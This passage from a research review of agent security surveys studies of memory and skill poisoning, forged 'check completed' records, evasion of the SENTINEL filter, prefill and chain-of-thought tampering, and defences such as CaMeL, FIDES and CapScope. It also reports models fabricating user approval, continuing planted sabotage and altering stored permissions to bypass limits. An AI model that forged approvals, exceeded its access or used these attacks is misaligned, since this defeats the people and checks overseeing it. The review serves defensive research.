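The second row starts near zero partly because the agent doesn't yet have the information it needs. In the delayed versions, it asks the user for that information and then uses the answer for the attacker's purpose. False information worked best overall, for example by leading the agent to delete the wrong product from an online shop.

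Models that resisted immediate attacks did not reliably resist delayed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed planted instructions in 6.2% of single-request tests but in 92.6% of tests where the instructions came from a skill. GPT-5.4 acted on false information in 0.7% of single-request tests but in 51.3% of tests where that information was in the conversation history.

Li and colleagues also measured separately how often agents saved the false information and how often they then acted on it. Across memory and skills, the agents saved it in 68.0% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 73.2% of those. The end-to-end rate is therefore 49.8%, which matches the average of the two figures in the table.

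A failed attack could still succeed later. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved an instruction to memory, the attack worked at the first opportunity in 41.0% of cases. When the researchers retried the failed cases in a fresh session, with no new malicious content, the total rose to 85.6%. For instructions saved to skills, the total rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%.

The main test favoured the attacker, because the next request could always activate the planted content. Waiting longer weakened some attacks. With Qwen3.5-Plus, the success rate of false information in the conversation history fell from 62.7% to 40.7% over 20 requests, but in skills it fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%.

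The attacks also worked outside the simulation, succeeding in about 40% of 150 cases for each of two models in OpenCode. These tests used real files, databases and web requests in isolated test folders.

### How summaries can preserve planted text

Many agents summarise or rewrite what they have seen before saving it. This removes some malicious text, but it can also remove the evidence of where a statement came from. For example, "The supplier's email gives a thirty-day limit" may become "Penalties start after thirty days". *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* notes that summarising prompts often don't tell the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. Repetition can also make a false claim seem important enough to keep.

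In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how summarising affects what they call memory control-flow attacks, in which a stored preference changes an agent's tool calls. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with pairs of one safe and one risky tool.

When the agents saved the planted text directly, the malicious preference entered memory in 97.2% to 100% of cases. When they summarised it first, the rate fell to between 61.1% and 63.9%, but the agents still chose the risky tool every time the preference survived the summary.

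Rewriting gave more protection in *Zombie Agents* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), which studied agents that read malicious web pages. Agents that stored their history word for word carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later rounds. When they stored reflections or refined lessons instead, the rate fell to about 3% to 15%. Even at these rates, an agent may have turned a malicious instruction into a rule that it follows repeatedly.

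The type of text probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Yang and colleagues used long sets of instructions, which a summary can discard as noise. Xu and colleagues used short preferences introduced through ordinary interaction with the agent, and a good summary should keep a user's preferences.

Deleting old messages doesn't reliably remove planted text either. In an agent that keeps only its recent history, ordinary injected text disappeared as new messages replaced it. Yang and colleagues planted text that led the agent to renew it before it was replaced, and it remained for more than 20 rounds. Their attack on searchable memory was less realistic. It exposed the agent to malicious content 300 times, and Torres and colleagues object that removing duplicates from memory would stop it.

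Correcting the agent in conversation may not help for long. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the agents returned to the risky tool in every case after a written correction, because the malicious entry was still in memory. Keeping the developer's rules in a separate store and telling the model to put them first worked better, but the results varied widely. GPT-5 mini then chose the risky tool in 5.6% to 8.3% of cases, depending on the software framework, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose it in 63.9% to 100%.

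## Can an agent tell that its own history or reasoning has been forged?

An attacker can plant false records of an agent's own work as well as false facts about the world. Suppose the purchasing assistant must confirm a supplier's bank details with the finance team before it prepares a payment. An intruder who can write to its memory could add a record stating that the confirmation has already taken place. The record contains no command to skip the step, but if it were true, skipping the step would be sensible.

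A false note that the assistant contacted the finance team last week is harder to check than a wrong number of days, because the model can compare the number with the contract but has no memory of last week to compare with the note.

Agents occasionally write such records without any attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes the model inventing a user message that approved a change to an experiment, then making the change. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model making up a quotation from the user to supply the explicit approval that a deletion needed. Anthropic saw each kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. An agent that later read either transcript would find what looked like genuine approval.

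### Forged records of completed checks

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes an attack called FARMA. The attacker can add entries to the store where an agent keeps its past decisions and label them as the agent's own. The first few entries record a safety step as complete, and later ones cite the earlier ones as precedent. Repetition makes the agent more likely to retrieve a forged entry. It also defeats filters that detect entries inconsistent with the majority, because the forged entries become the majority.

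The researchers tried FARMA on three simulated agents. One validates patient records before importing them into a hospital database, one looks up facts before answering questions, and one compares products before buying. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted safely with a clean memory and unsafely with the forged one. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 100% of 50 trials for the hospital agent, 52% for the question-answering agent and 48% for the shopping agent. The success rate for the hospital agent was also 100% with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

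The researchers think the difference comes from what other information the agent had when it made its decision. The question-answering agent had search passages and the shopping agent had product listings, while the hospital agent had nothing to weigh against the forged entries. A purchasing assistant deciding whether to repeat a bank check would probably be more like the hospital agent.

### A filter that judged the wording

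The same researchers built a filter called SENTINEL, which examines entries before the agent stores them. It has five layers, but one of them, the Reasoning Guard, did all the measurable work against FARMA. It gives each entry a score:

F = Σ w_i × s_i

Each s_i measures one sign of forgery on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weight w_i is 0.2. The five signs are a source that doesn't match the content, a claim of more precedents than the store contains, a high density of stock phrases, an implausibly perfect record, and a typical opening. The filter rejects an entry if F is above 0.5, which requires at least three signs.

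SENTINEL cut FARMA's success rate to 0% for the hospital and shopping agents and 6% for the question-answering agent, and it wrongly rejected none of 326 genuine entries. But the researchers compiled the filter's list of stock phrases from FARMA's own templates, so the filter was tested on text it had been built to recognise. They acknowledge that it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased the entries.

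*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) measured how badly the Reasoning Guard failed by rebuilding it and testing it in three similar scenarios. The table shows the attack's success rate, based on 180 trials per cell for the original forgeries and 300 for the reworded ones.

| Model | Original, no filter | Original, SENTINEL | Reworded, no filter | Reworded, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
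| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 98.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% | 44.3% | 44.3% |

Rewording the notes took little skill. Rahman and Kim gave a language model SENTINEL's list of signs and asked it to write notes that avoided them. The first note worked against both GPT models, and the fourth against Llama.

A stricter filter would reject more genuine notes, because genuine notes describe completed work in much the same words as forged ones. In Rahman and Kim's tests, SENTINEL already blocked 33% of the cases in which the agent could legitimately skip a step. That figure depends on their choice of examples, since they used three styles of genuine note and made one resemble a forgery. It is compatible with the earlier result of no false rejections in 326 entries, but it shows that the earlier result depends on how an agent writes its logs.

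They also built a detector that looks for entries unlike the agent's usual notes. Reworded forgeries still succeeded in 85% of trials with both GPT models. Genuine notes received familiarity scores from 0.111 to 0.286 and reworded forgeries from 0.100 to 0.294, so a threshold could barely separate them. The detector compared only words, and one that compared meanings might do somewhat better.

### Do stronger models make the attack easier?

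Rahman and Kim argue that the threat grows as models improve. Reworded forgeries imply that a check is complete without stating it directly. They suggest that Llama-3.1-8B often misses this implication, while the GPT models understand it and act on it.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper's figures support it only weakly. The original forgeries worked every time on all three models, and the reworded ones worked equally well on GPT-4o and the less capable GPT-4o-mini. When the language model wrote the forgeries, 100% of its notes succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, 77% against GPT-4o and 62% against Llama, which puts the strongest model, GPT-4o, in the middle. These percentages aren't comparable with the table because they count notes instead of trials and come from the hospital scenario alone.

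The claim therefore rests mainly on one small model doing better than two larger ones from a single company. All three date from 2024, and neither FARMA study included a newer model. Greater capability gave no protection among these models, but the results can't show whether that holds for the models people use now.

### Edits to a model's chain of thought

An adversary might also directly alter the agent's reasoning, or chain of thought, if it is stored in readable form. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such edits.

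They used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. The problems were 198 graduate-level science questions, 200 questions from a broad academic test and 30 problems from a mathematics competition. In the detection tests, the researchers altered half the chains, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Without a warning that someone might have changed their reasoning, the models did no better than chance. The researchers then included this warning in all the main detection tests. In separate tests, they told the models that someone had edited their reasoning and what kind of edit it was, and asked them to locate it.

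| Edit | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant step | Detect it; locate it | Usually the easiest to detect; located in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases |
| Delete the second half | Detect it | Mostly no better than chance on two of the three datasets |
| Replace the chain with another model's | Detect it | Slightly above chance at best in most cases, sometimes below |
| Paraphrase the whole passage | Detect it | Usually close to chance, sometimes below |
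| Delete one step | Locate it | Located in only a few percent of cases |
| Paraphrase one step | Locate it | Located in only a few percent of cases |

The location figures are for the academic test. GPT-OSS found the fewest inserted steps and Qwen the most.

An agent has to continue from its earlier reasoning, so the researchers also altered the first half of a chain and asked the model to report any changes while it completed the rest. Accuracy was usually similar to or lower than when models judged a finished chain.

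Models were no better at spotting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. On the academic test, the difference was not statistically significant for any of the four models. They seem to have looked for anything odd in the text, without recognising their own way of thinking.

The inserted step was a sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which stands out in a geometry problem. When the inserted sentence was instead relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, detection fell below chance. This result matters more for security because an attacker who wants to influence a task has no reason to write about something unrelated.

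The models sometimes caught subtler changes. Kimi located a deleted step because the reasoning went from answer option G straight to option I, and Qwen detected a replaced chain because its option labels didn't match the question. In both cases, the text contained a gap or a contradiction, but a forged record of a completed check may contain neither.

Napa and colleagues ran each of the 30 competition problems only once, so their rates are imprecise. They also didn't try to make the models skip a safety step, so their study measures whether models notice edits but not how much harm the edits could do.

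### Prefilled turns

Napa and colleagues inserted the altered reasoning by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's turn for it. The model then continues from that text as if it had written it. Developers can use prefilling to set the format of an answer, and safety researchers use it to put a model in a situation that rarely arises on its own. Attackers use it to make a model continue something it would have refused to begin.

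Prefilling can also mean inserting a whole earlier turn. In its June card, Anthropic distinguishes this from starting a turn for the model to finish, which outside users generally can't do with Claude Opus 4.6 or later models. Someone who can edit an agent's stored transcript may still insert a complete turn, although the newer checks on reasoning blocks can reject some altered histories.

Anthropic found Mythos 5 somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks, which plant text as if the model had written it. When the planted text consisted of complete turns, Mythos 5 did about as badly as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute gave models a false history in which they had begun to sabotage AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview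 and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The institute cautions that such histories may never occur in real use.

The key findings in the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 include that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. This weakness is related to the one that prefilling exploits, but the key findings don't mention prefilling.

A model can continue a planted history without mistaking it for its own, so Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), measured separately whether models recognise planted text. They asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as independent and big-budget video games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then planted text favouring the other option in the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the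 model whether someone else had written any of its text.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these forgeries, depending on where the forged text was, and raised no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of forged text it flagged and the share of genuine text it accepted) was 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of forged reasoning. But Claude's interface didn't let the researchers alter its hidden reasoning, so they put imitation reasoning in the visible answer.

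Detecting a forgery and resisting it were largely separate. When the planted text was the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but still followed it in 28% of cases. When the text was an earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference without flagging the forgery, also in 28% of cases. Much of this resistance seems to come from the model reverting to what it would normally say. That offers little protection against a false record of a routine check, because such a record doesn't contradict any preference.

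When judging whether they had written an agent transcript, the models often relied on superficial clues. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim coding work as its own if the work had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and its answers changed when the researchers removed the tags.

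A more controlled test gave 14 models the same conversations, with some turns replaced. Opus 4.6 was best at detecting the replacements, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected to a replaced turn, and they rarely did so. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, also found that models' ability to detect tampering was inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

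### Could better models or training solve this?

Napa and colleagues expect closed frontier models to detect changes better than the models they tested, and they note that nobody had trained those models for the task. Results for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 partly support this expectation, since both beat chance and Opus 4.5 improved greatly when the prompt explained what to look for. A developer could ask an agent to inspect its history before every important action.

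Newer models don't reliably do better, however. Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 but continued planted sabotage far more often. According to PulseAugur's *LLMs fail to reliably self-report adversarial prefill attacks, study finds*, none of the ten open-weight models that researchers tested reliably recognised planted text. Three kinds of fine-tuning improved the researchers' measure of self-report but also made prefill attacks more successful on most of the models.

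A trained detector could fail for the same reason as SENTINEL. If it learns the style of current forgeries, it may miss later ones written in a different style. Wang and colleagues found that Claude models detected forged reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it, and that detection fell when the forgery imitated the target model's responses.

Forgeries are also likely to be rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. Suppose a detector catches 90% of forged entries and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones, and one entry in 1,000 is forged. Out of 100,000 entries, it would catch 90 forgeries, miss ten, and flag 1,998 genuine entries, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. This would be tolerable if the agent responded to a warning by repeating a quick check, but not if it stopped the task or deleted the memory.

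Even an agent that read its records perfectly couldn't always tell a false one from a true one, because the two can be identical word for word. A note saying that the finance team confirmed the bank details, for example, can read the same whether or not they did. The agent could ignore its records and repeat every check. When Rahman and Kim tested this policy, no attack succeeded, but the agent could no longer skip steps it had already completed. They propose instead that the agent skip a step only when a separate ledger, which the attacker can't write to, shows that the step took place.

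## Does isolating untrusted data from planning stop manipulation?

Training an agent to distrust outside text or spot a forged record relies on the model to notice the attack. Developers can instead design the software so that outside text never reaches the model that chooses the agent's actions. Such designs are good at stopping an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but they are weaker against false information inside a planned step, and most make the agent less useful.

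### Two models with different jobs

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees emails, web pages or tool results. The quarantined model reads that outside material and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller runs the tools, stores each result under a name such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.

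In the supplier task, the manager asks for a reply to the supplier's email about late-delivery penalties. The privileged model plans to fetch the email, open that supplier's contract, have the quarantined model draft a reply from the two documents, and show the manager the draft. Suppose the email contains the extra paragraph that makes competitors' contract terms look relevant. Only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't search the contracts. The plan includes only this supplier's contract, so the competitors' prices never reach the draft.

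A false value can still pass through. If the email says that penalties start after thirty days, the quarantined model may write "thirty" in the draft even though the contract says ten. In a payment task, it may extract the attacker's account number from a fraudulent email, and the controller will put that number in the payment form.

Willison saw other weaknesses from the start. The quarantined model could write a message that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website. One programming mistake that shows outside text to the privileged model would undo the protection. Willison let the privileged model see the quarantined model's answers only when the controller can verify them, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. He called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

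### CaMeL: a plan written as code

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds checks on the data that passes between steps. Their example of the gap in the older design is a request to send Bob a document, where the assistant takes Bob's address from meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can redirect the document without changing the plan. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, CaMeL closes this gap by recording where each value came from. A payment to the supplier would go as follows:

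1. The privileged model reads the manager's request and the tool descriptors, and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from an outside document, such as an account number, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags, so an account number taken from an email counts as coming from that email.
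4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

The company could write a policy that allows payments only to account numbers from the finance team's supplier register. A number from an email would then fail the check, however convincing the email. For less clear cases, the system can ask the user to approve the call. The policy would not stop a payment to an account number that an intruder had put in the register.

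The split also limits who can read the agent's intermediate state. The company that provides the privileged model receives the user's request but not the tool results. Extracting a value is easier than writing a plan, so a smaller quarantined model might be enough, and it could run on the user's computer.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail near the end. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. The software maps every order in which the plan's steps could happen and searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as one requiring the finance team's approval before any payment. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan. The map overestimates what loops can do, so the check may reject some safe plans.

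Wen and colleagues, whose own system competes with CaMeL, tested both with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in banking, travel and office work. Attackers achieved their goal in 30.66% of attack cases with no defence and in none with CaMeL. But without attacks, CaMeL completed only 29.97% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54% for the undefended agent.

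### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags use information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. The system labels each piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. Integrity labels record whether data is trusted, and confidentiality labels record who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES as combining these labels with Willison's two models.

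Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules that FIDES follows. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read both x and y may read something made from them:

readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The agent may send a text only if every recipient is among the text's permitted readers. Suppose the manager and the supplier may read the supplier's email, and the manager, the legal team and the supplier may read the supplier's contract. Only the manager and the supplier may read both, so the agent may send the supplier a reply based on them. If the reply also drew on a competitor's contract, which only the manager, the legal team and the competitor may read, the manager would be its only permitted reader, and the system would block the email to the supplier.

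A second policy lets the agent take actions with consequences, such as sending a message, only if the decision came from a context containing no untrusted data. Under this rule, an ordinary agent could take no such action after reading a single email, because its context would stay untrusted for the rest of the task. Piet and colleagues' strictest defence against Trojan Hippo had the same drawback. To avoid this, FIDES hides a tool result in a variable if showing it would make the planning model's context less trusted or more confidential, and leaves other results visible.

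The planning model can ask a quarantined model a question about a hidden variable and fix the form of the answer in advance. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, too little to contain a malicious instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. But a false answer can still cause harm. If the question is whether the supplier delivered late, a false "yes" could start a penalty claim.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without policy checks, every planner, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks. FIDES probably did so because it lets its planning model open a hidden variable when needed and relies on the policies to restrict what the model does afterwards.

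FIDES assumes that tool descriptors are trustworthy, and CaMeL's planner also relies on them. An attacker who can write a descriptor, as in Invariant Labs' demonstration, can therefore reach the planning model directly. A company using either design still has to vet its tools.

### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee in information-flow control is noninterference, which means that untrusted inputs cannot affect protected outputs. Let P be a program, and let x and x′ be two inputs with identical trusted parts. Noninterference requires:

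trusted part of P(x) = trusted part of P(x′)

An attacker could then rewrite every email in the inbox without changing any trusted output. The same definition covers secrets if "public" replaces "trusted", so changing a secret must not change anything the public can see.

FIDES gives a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy. It prevents the agent from copying a secret into a message that the wrong person can read, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. The agents that registered through a user's union revealed the user's membership in this way. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or packet sizes. Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference as too restrictive, because it would mean that an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use a tool whose effects outsiders can see.

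*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two leaks that CaMeL misses despite its careful tracking. The first is in how the interpreter marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it. If the condition causes the program to skip the change, the variable stays marked as public, although its unchanged value reveals something about the secret. The second occurs because CaMeL tries again after a policy refuses an action. Each refusal can reveal one bit, and the retry loop doesn't track this, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret.

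Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and checked the proof in Lean. A model's output is partly random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of different results. It makes one allowance, which is that protected data may affect whether a run finishes. The allowance has a limit:

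Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

Here μ and ν are the probabilities of the observable results for two inputs that look the same to the observer. Δ is half the sum of the differences between them, and div is the probability that a run doesn't finish. If 4% of runs don't finish with either input, Δ is at most 0.04. If every run finishes, Δ is zero.

An agent written in LLMbda resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The two successful attacks are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that labels follow the data but not that the labels and policies are right. LLMbda lets a programmer declare an untrusted value trusted, which real tasks sometimes require. The declaration weakens the integrity guarantee but not the confidentiality guarantee, and a reviewer can find it in the code.

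### Letting selected facts back into the context

CaMeL's planner writes its program before it sees any tool results. AgentSys, which Wen and colleagues built, lets the main agent see selected facts and revise its plan between tool calls. Before each call, the main agent lists the fields it expects back, such as a supplier's name and a delivery date. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and fills in those fields. The main agent receives only the completed fields, and AgentSys then discards the worker and the raw text.

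This counters the append rule, which leaves a malicious sentence in the context for the rest of the task. It also keeps the context short, which may explain why AgentSys completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the undefended agent.

A worker may call further tools while it fills in the form. If a call could change something outside the agent, a language model acting as a validator compares it with the user's request. The validator never sees the raw tool result. If the validator refuses, another model deletes anything in the result that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of times. Wen and colleagues removed these parts in turn to see what each contributed, again using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo.

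| Version of AgentSys | Attack cases in which the attacker succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.78% | 64.36% |
| Isolated workers only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Validator and cleaning, without isolated workers | 8.62% | 62.49% |
| Isolated workers, with every result cleaned and no validator | 0.18% | 50.85% |

Isolation accounted for most of the measured drop in successful attacks, but AgentSys gives no guarantee like CaMeL's. A text field can still carry an attacker's words to the main agent, which checks only that the form is valid JSON, a standard data format, and doesn't strictly enforce the fields it asked for. If the supplier's email gives a false delivery date, the worker will put that date in the correct field.

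### Separate channels and separate access

Marking outside text as untrusted is much easier than splitting an agent in two. Rahman and Kim (2026) compared the two approaches in *The Framing Gap*. Their agent held a made-up secret and had to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret elsewhere, presented as a routine technical step. On GPT-4o, ten openly worded kinds of attack never worked, but the agent leaked the secret in 40% of trials with the disguised versions.

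For the comparison of defences, they used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

| Defence | Trials in which the disguised attack leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Page placed in a separate input channel | 38.8% |
| Separate channel, with a model trained to ignore instructions in it (SecAlign) | 32.5% |
| Messages allowed only to approved destinations | 0% |
| Planner that never sees the page, and reader that never holds the secret | 0% |

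Rahman and Kim ran each condition only once, so they don't claim that a separate channel makes matters worse. Elsewhere in the study, two runs of the same set-up differed by about 8 points. SecAlign blocked a simple injection in all 20 trials, so it was working as designed but didn't generalise to the disguised attack. The result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that role tags influence a model without giving it a firm boundary.

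A stronger model might resist more of these attacks in the first three conditions. The zero for the planner-reader split depends much less on the model, because the reader has no secret to reveal and the planner never receives the attacker's text. For the same reason, Rahman and Kim call the result structural rather than a discovery about the model. The split version wrote an adequate summary in nine of ten runs, but the task was easy for this design because the plan was the same whatever the page said. The approved list of destinations worked equally well and would suit a company whose agent writes only to known addresses.

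### When one agent instructs another

In large tasks, one agent often delegates work to others. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent's planner never saw the instruction, but its program put the summary into a message to a third agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to the attacker.

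Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. All three agents followed CaMeL's rules, but the attacker's text became trusted just by passing from one agent to another. Text saved to memory can regain authority in a similar way when an agent later loads it into its system prompt.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and any data, which stays in named variables that the planner can use but not read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the data keeps its tags when it moves to the next agent.

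The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent used boundary laundering. Without CaMeL, the success rate varied widely between models and was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against attackers who adapt to it.

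CaMeL ran without any data policies in this test, so the zero applies to attacks that change the plan but not to every attack that supplies a false value. Multi-CaMeL also has the interpreter's problem with skipped changes. Its guarantee applies to agents arranged in a hierarchy, in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. Agents that share a memory or message one another freely would need further rules.

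### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Isolation works best when the planner can decide what to do without reading the data. Costa and colleagues define this precisely. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data is d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is a data-independent task, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. Completing today's items on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the items determine which tools the agent needs. If the manager says "answer the supplier's question about penalties", the planner can include a step to open the contract. But if the request is only "deal with this email", the planner can't determine whether the task requires a contract, a calendar or a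 payment form.

A program can include branches, such as one that starts a claim if the delivery was late. Outside data then determines which branch runs, so an attacker who changes the delivery date can start the claim but can't add an action that the program doesn't contain. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation of their guarantee, although noninterference would rule it out.

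Most of the task failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw with CaMeL came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it discovers it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take only the paths in its program. In some industrial maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or period. The coordinating program didn't check for this, so it continued. A purchasing assistant could similarly quote last year's contract instead of the current one, even with no attacker involved.

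### Policies and lost usefulness

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. A policy that lets the assistant email any known contact would allow it to send one supplier's prices to another, while one that bars outside data from every email would prevent it from answering suppliers. Systems can refer doubtful cases to the user, but people who see many approval requests tend to click "yes" without reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues list policy maintenance and approval fatigue among CaMeL's limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

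Strict policies also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, CaMeL completed half as many tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. The LLMbda agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did with its checks off, so part of CaMeL's loss seems to come from how it tracks and checks data.

Planning in advance appears to lower success rates less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, again without data policies. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two.

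Those losses are much smaller than the 34 points in Wen and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini. The tasks differ, but model strength probably explains part of the gap, since a weaker model is more likely to write a faulty program. Preparation also matters, because a CaMeL planner needs the format of a tool's result in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues added this information to every tool description. A company that also enforced data policies should expect to lose more than 13 points, even with a strong model.

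### Limiting what a misled agent can do

A company can also assume that an attacker will mislead the model and restrict the agent's permissions in advance. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, take this approach with an agent for hotel staff. Many business systems let the caller name the customer or branch whose records it wants, and then check that the user has access. With an agent, text from an attacker can influence that choice. If the user has access to several hotels, a misled agent can reach all of them:

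reachable records = union of the records of every hotel the user may access

Baig and colleagues removed the hotel's identifier from the tool, so the agent can't request a particular hotel. Instead, the server determines the hotel from the user's login. They compared the designs with and without the identifier in 373 trials across eight model configurations. In these trials, the user had access to three hotels and was working on one.

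In 41 trials with the ordinary tool, the agent received a plausible business reason to look up another hotel. It tried in 26 of them, and the server returned the data every time because the user had access. The newest models declined in all 15 of their trials, but the tool would have returned the data to them too. After the researchers removed the identifier, no agent obtained another hotel's records through the tool in 56 trials. In 12 of those trials, however, agents got around the restriction because the test stored the user's permissions where the agents could change them. The full design puts the permissions in a digitally signed credential that the agent can't forge.

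*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies the same idea to coding agents. Before its system, CapScope, reads any project file, a model uses the developer's request and the list of file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. The software then fixes the session's permissions based on this prediction and gives each agent only the ones it needs. For example, an agent that runs tests can't edit the program, so a malicious message in the test output can't make it do so.

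In tests on five repair tasks, the attacker's action ran in 3 of 75 attempts with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three other permission schemes. Agents completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the others, so the protection had little effect on how many repairs succeeded on these tasks. CapScope doesn't keep data confidential, because an agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy secrets between them. An allowed command may also run malicious code from the project itself, so developers still need a sandbox.

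The purchasing assistant could receive permission only to open one supplier's contract and write to that supplier. Even if the email completely misled it, the assistant could not reveal a competitor's prices. It could still wrongly tell the supplier that penalties start after thirty days, because doing so requires only the access it already has.

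## How can stored state be checked before the agent relies on it?

An agent can't reliably recognise a forged note by reading it, so a check has to compare the note with something the attacker can't change, such as a secret key or a record on another machine. Researchers have built several such checks, which test for different things.

| Question | What the check uses | What it catches in the supplier task | What it misses |
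|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote this? | The keys of authorised writers | A note that an intruder added overnight | A false note from a hijacked plugin with permission to write |
| What did it come from? | A record of each entry's sources | A payment to an account number taken from an email | A wrong figure that the manager typed |
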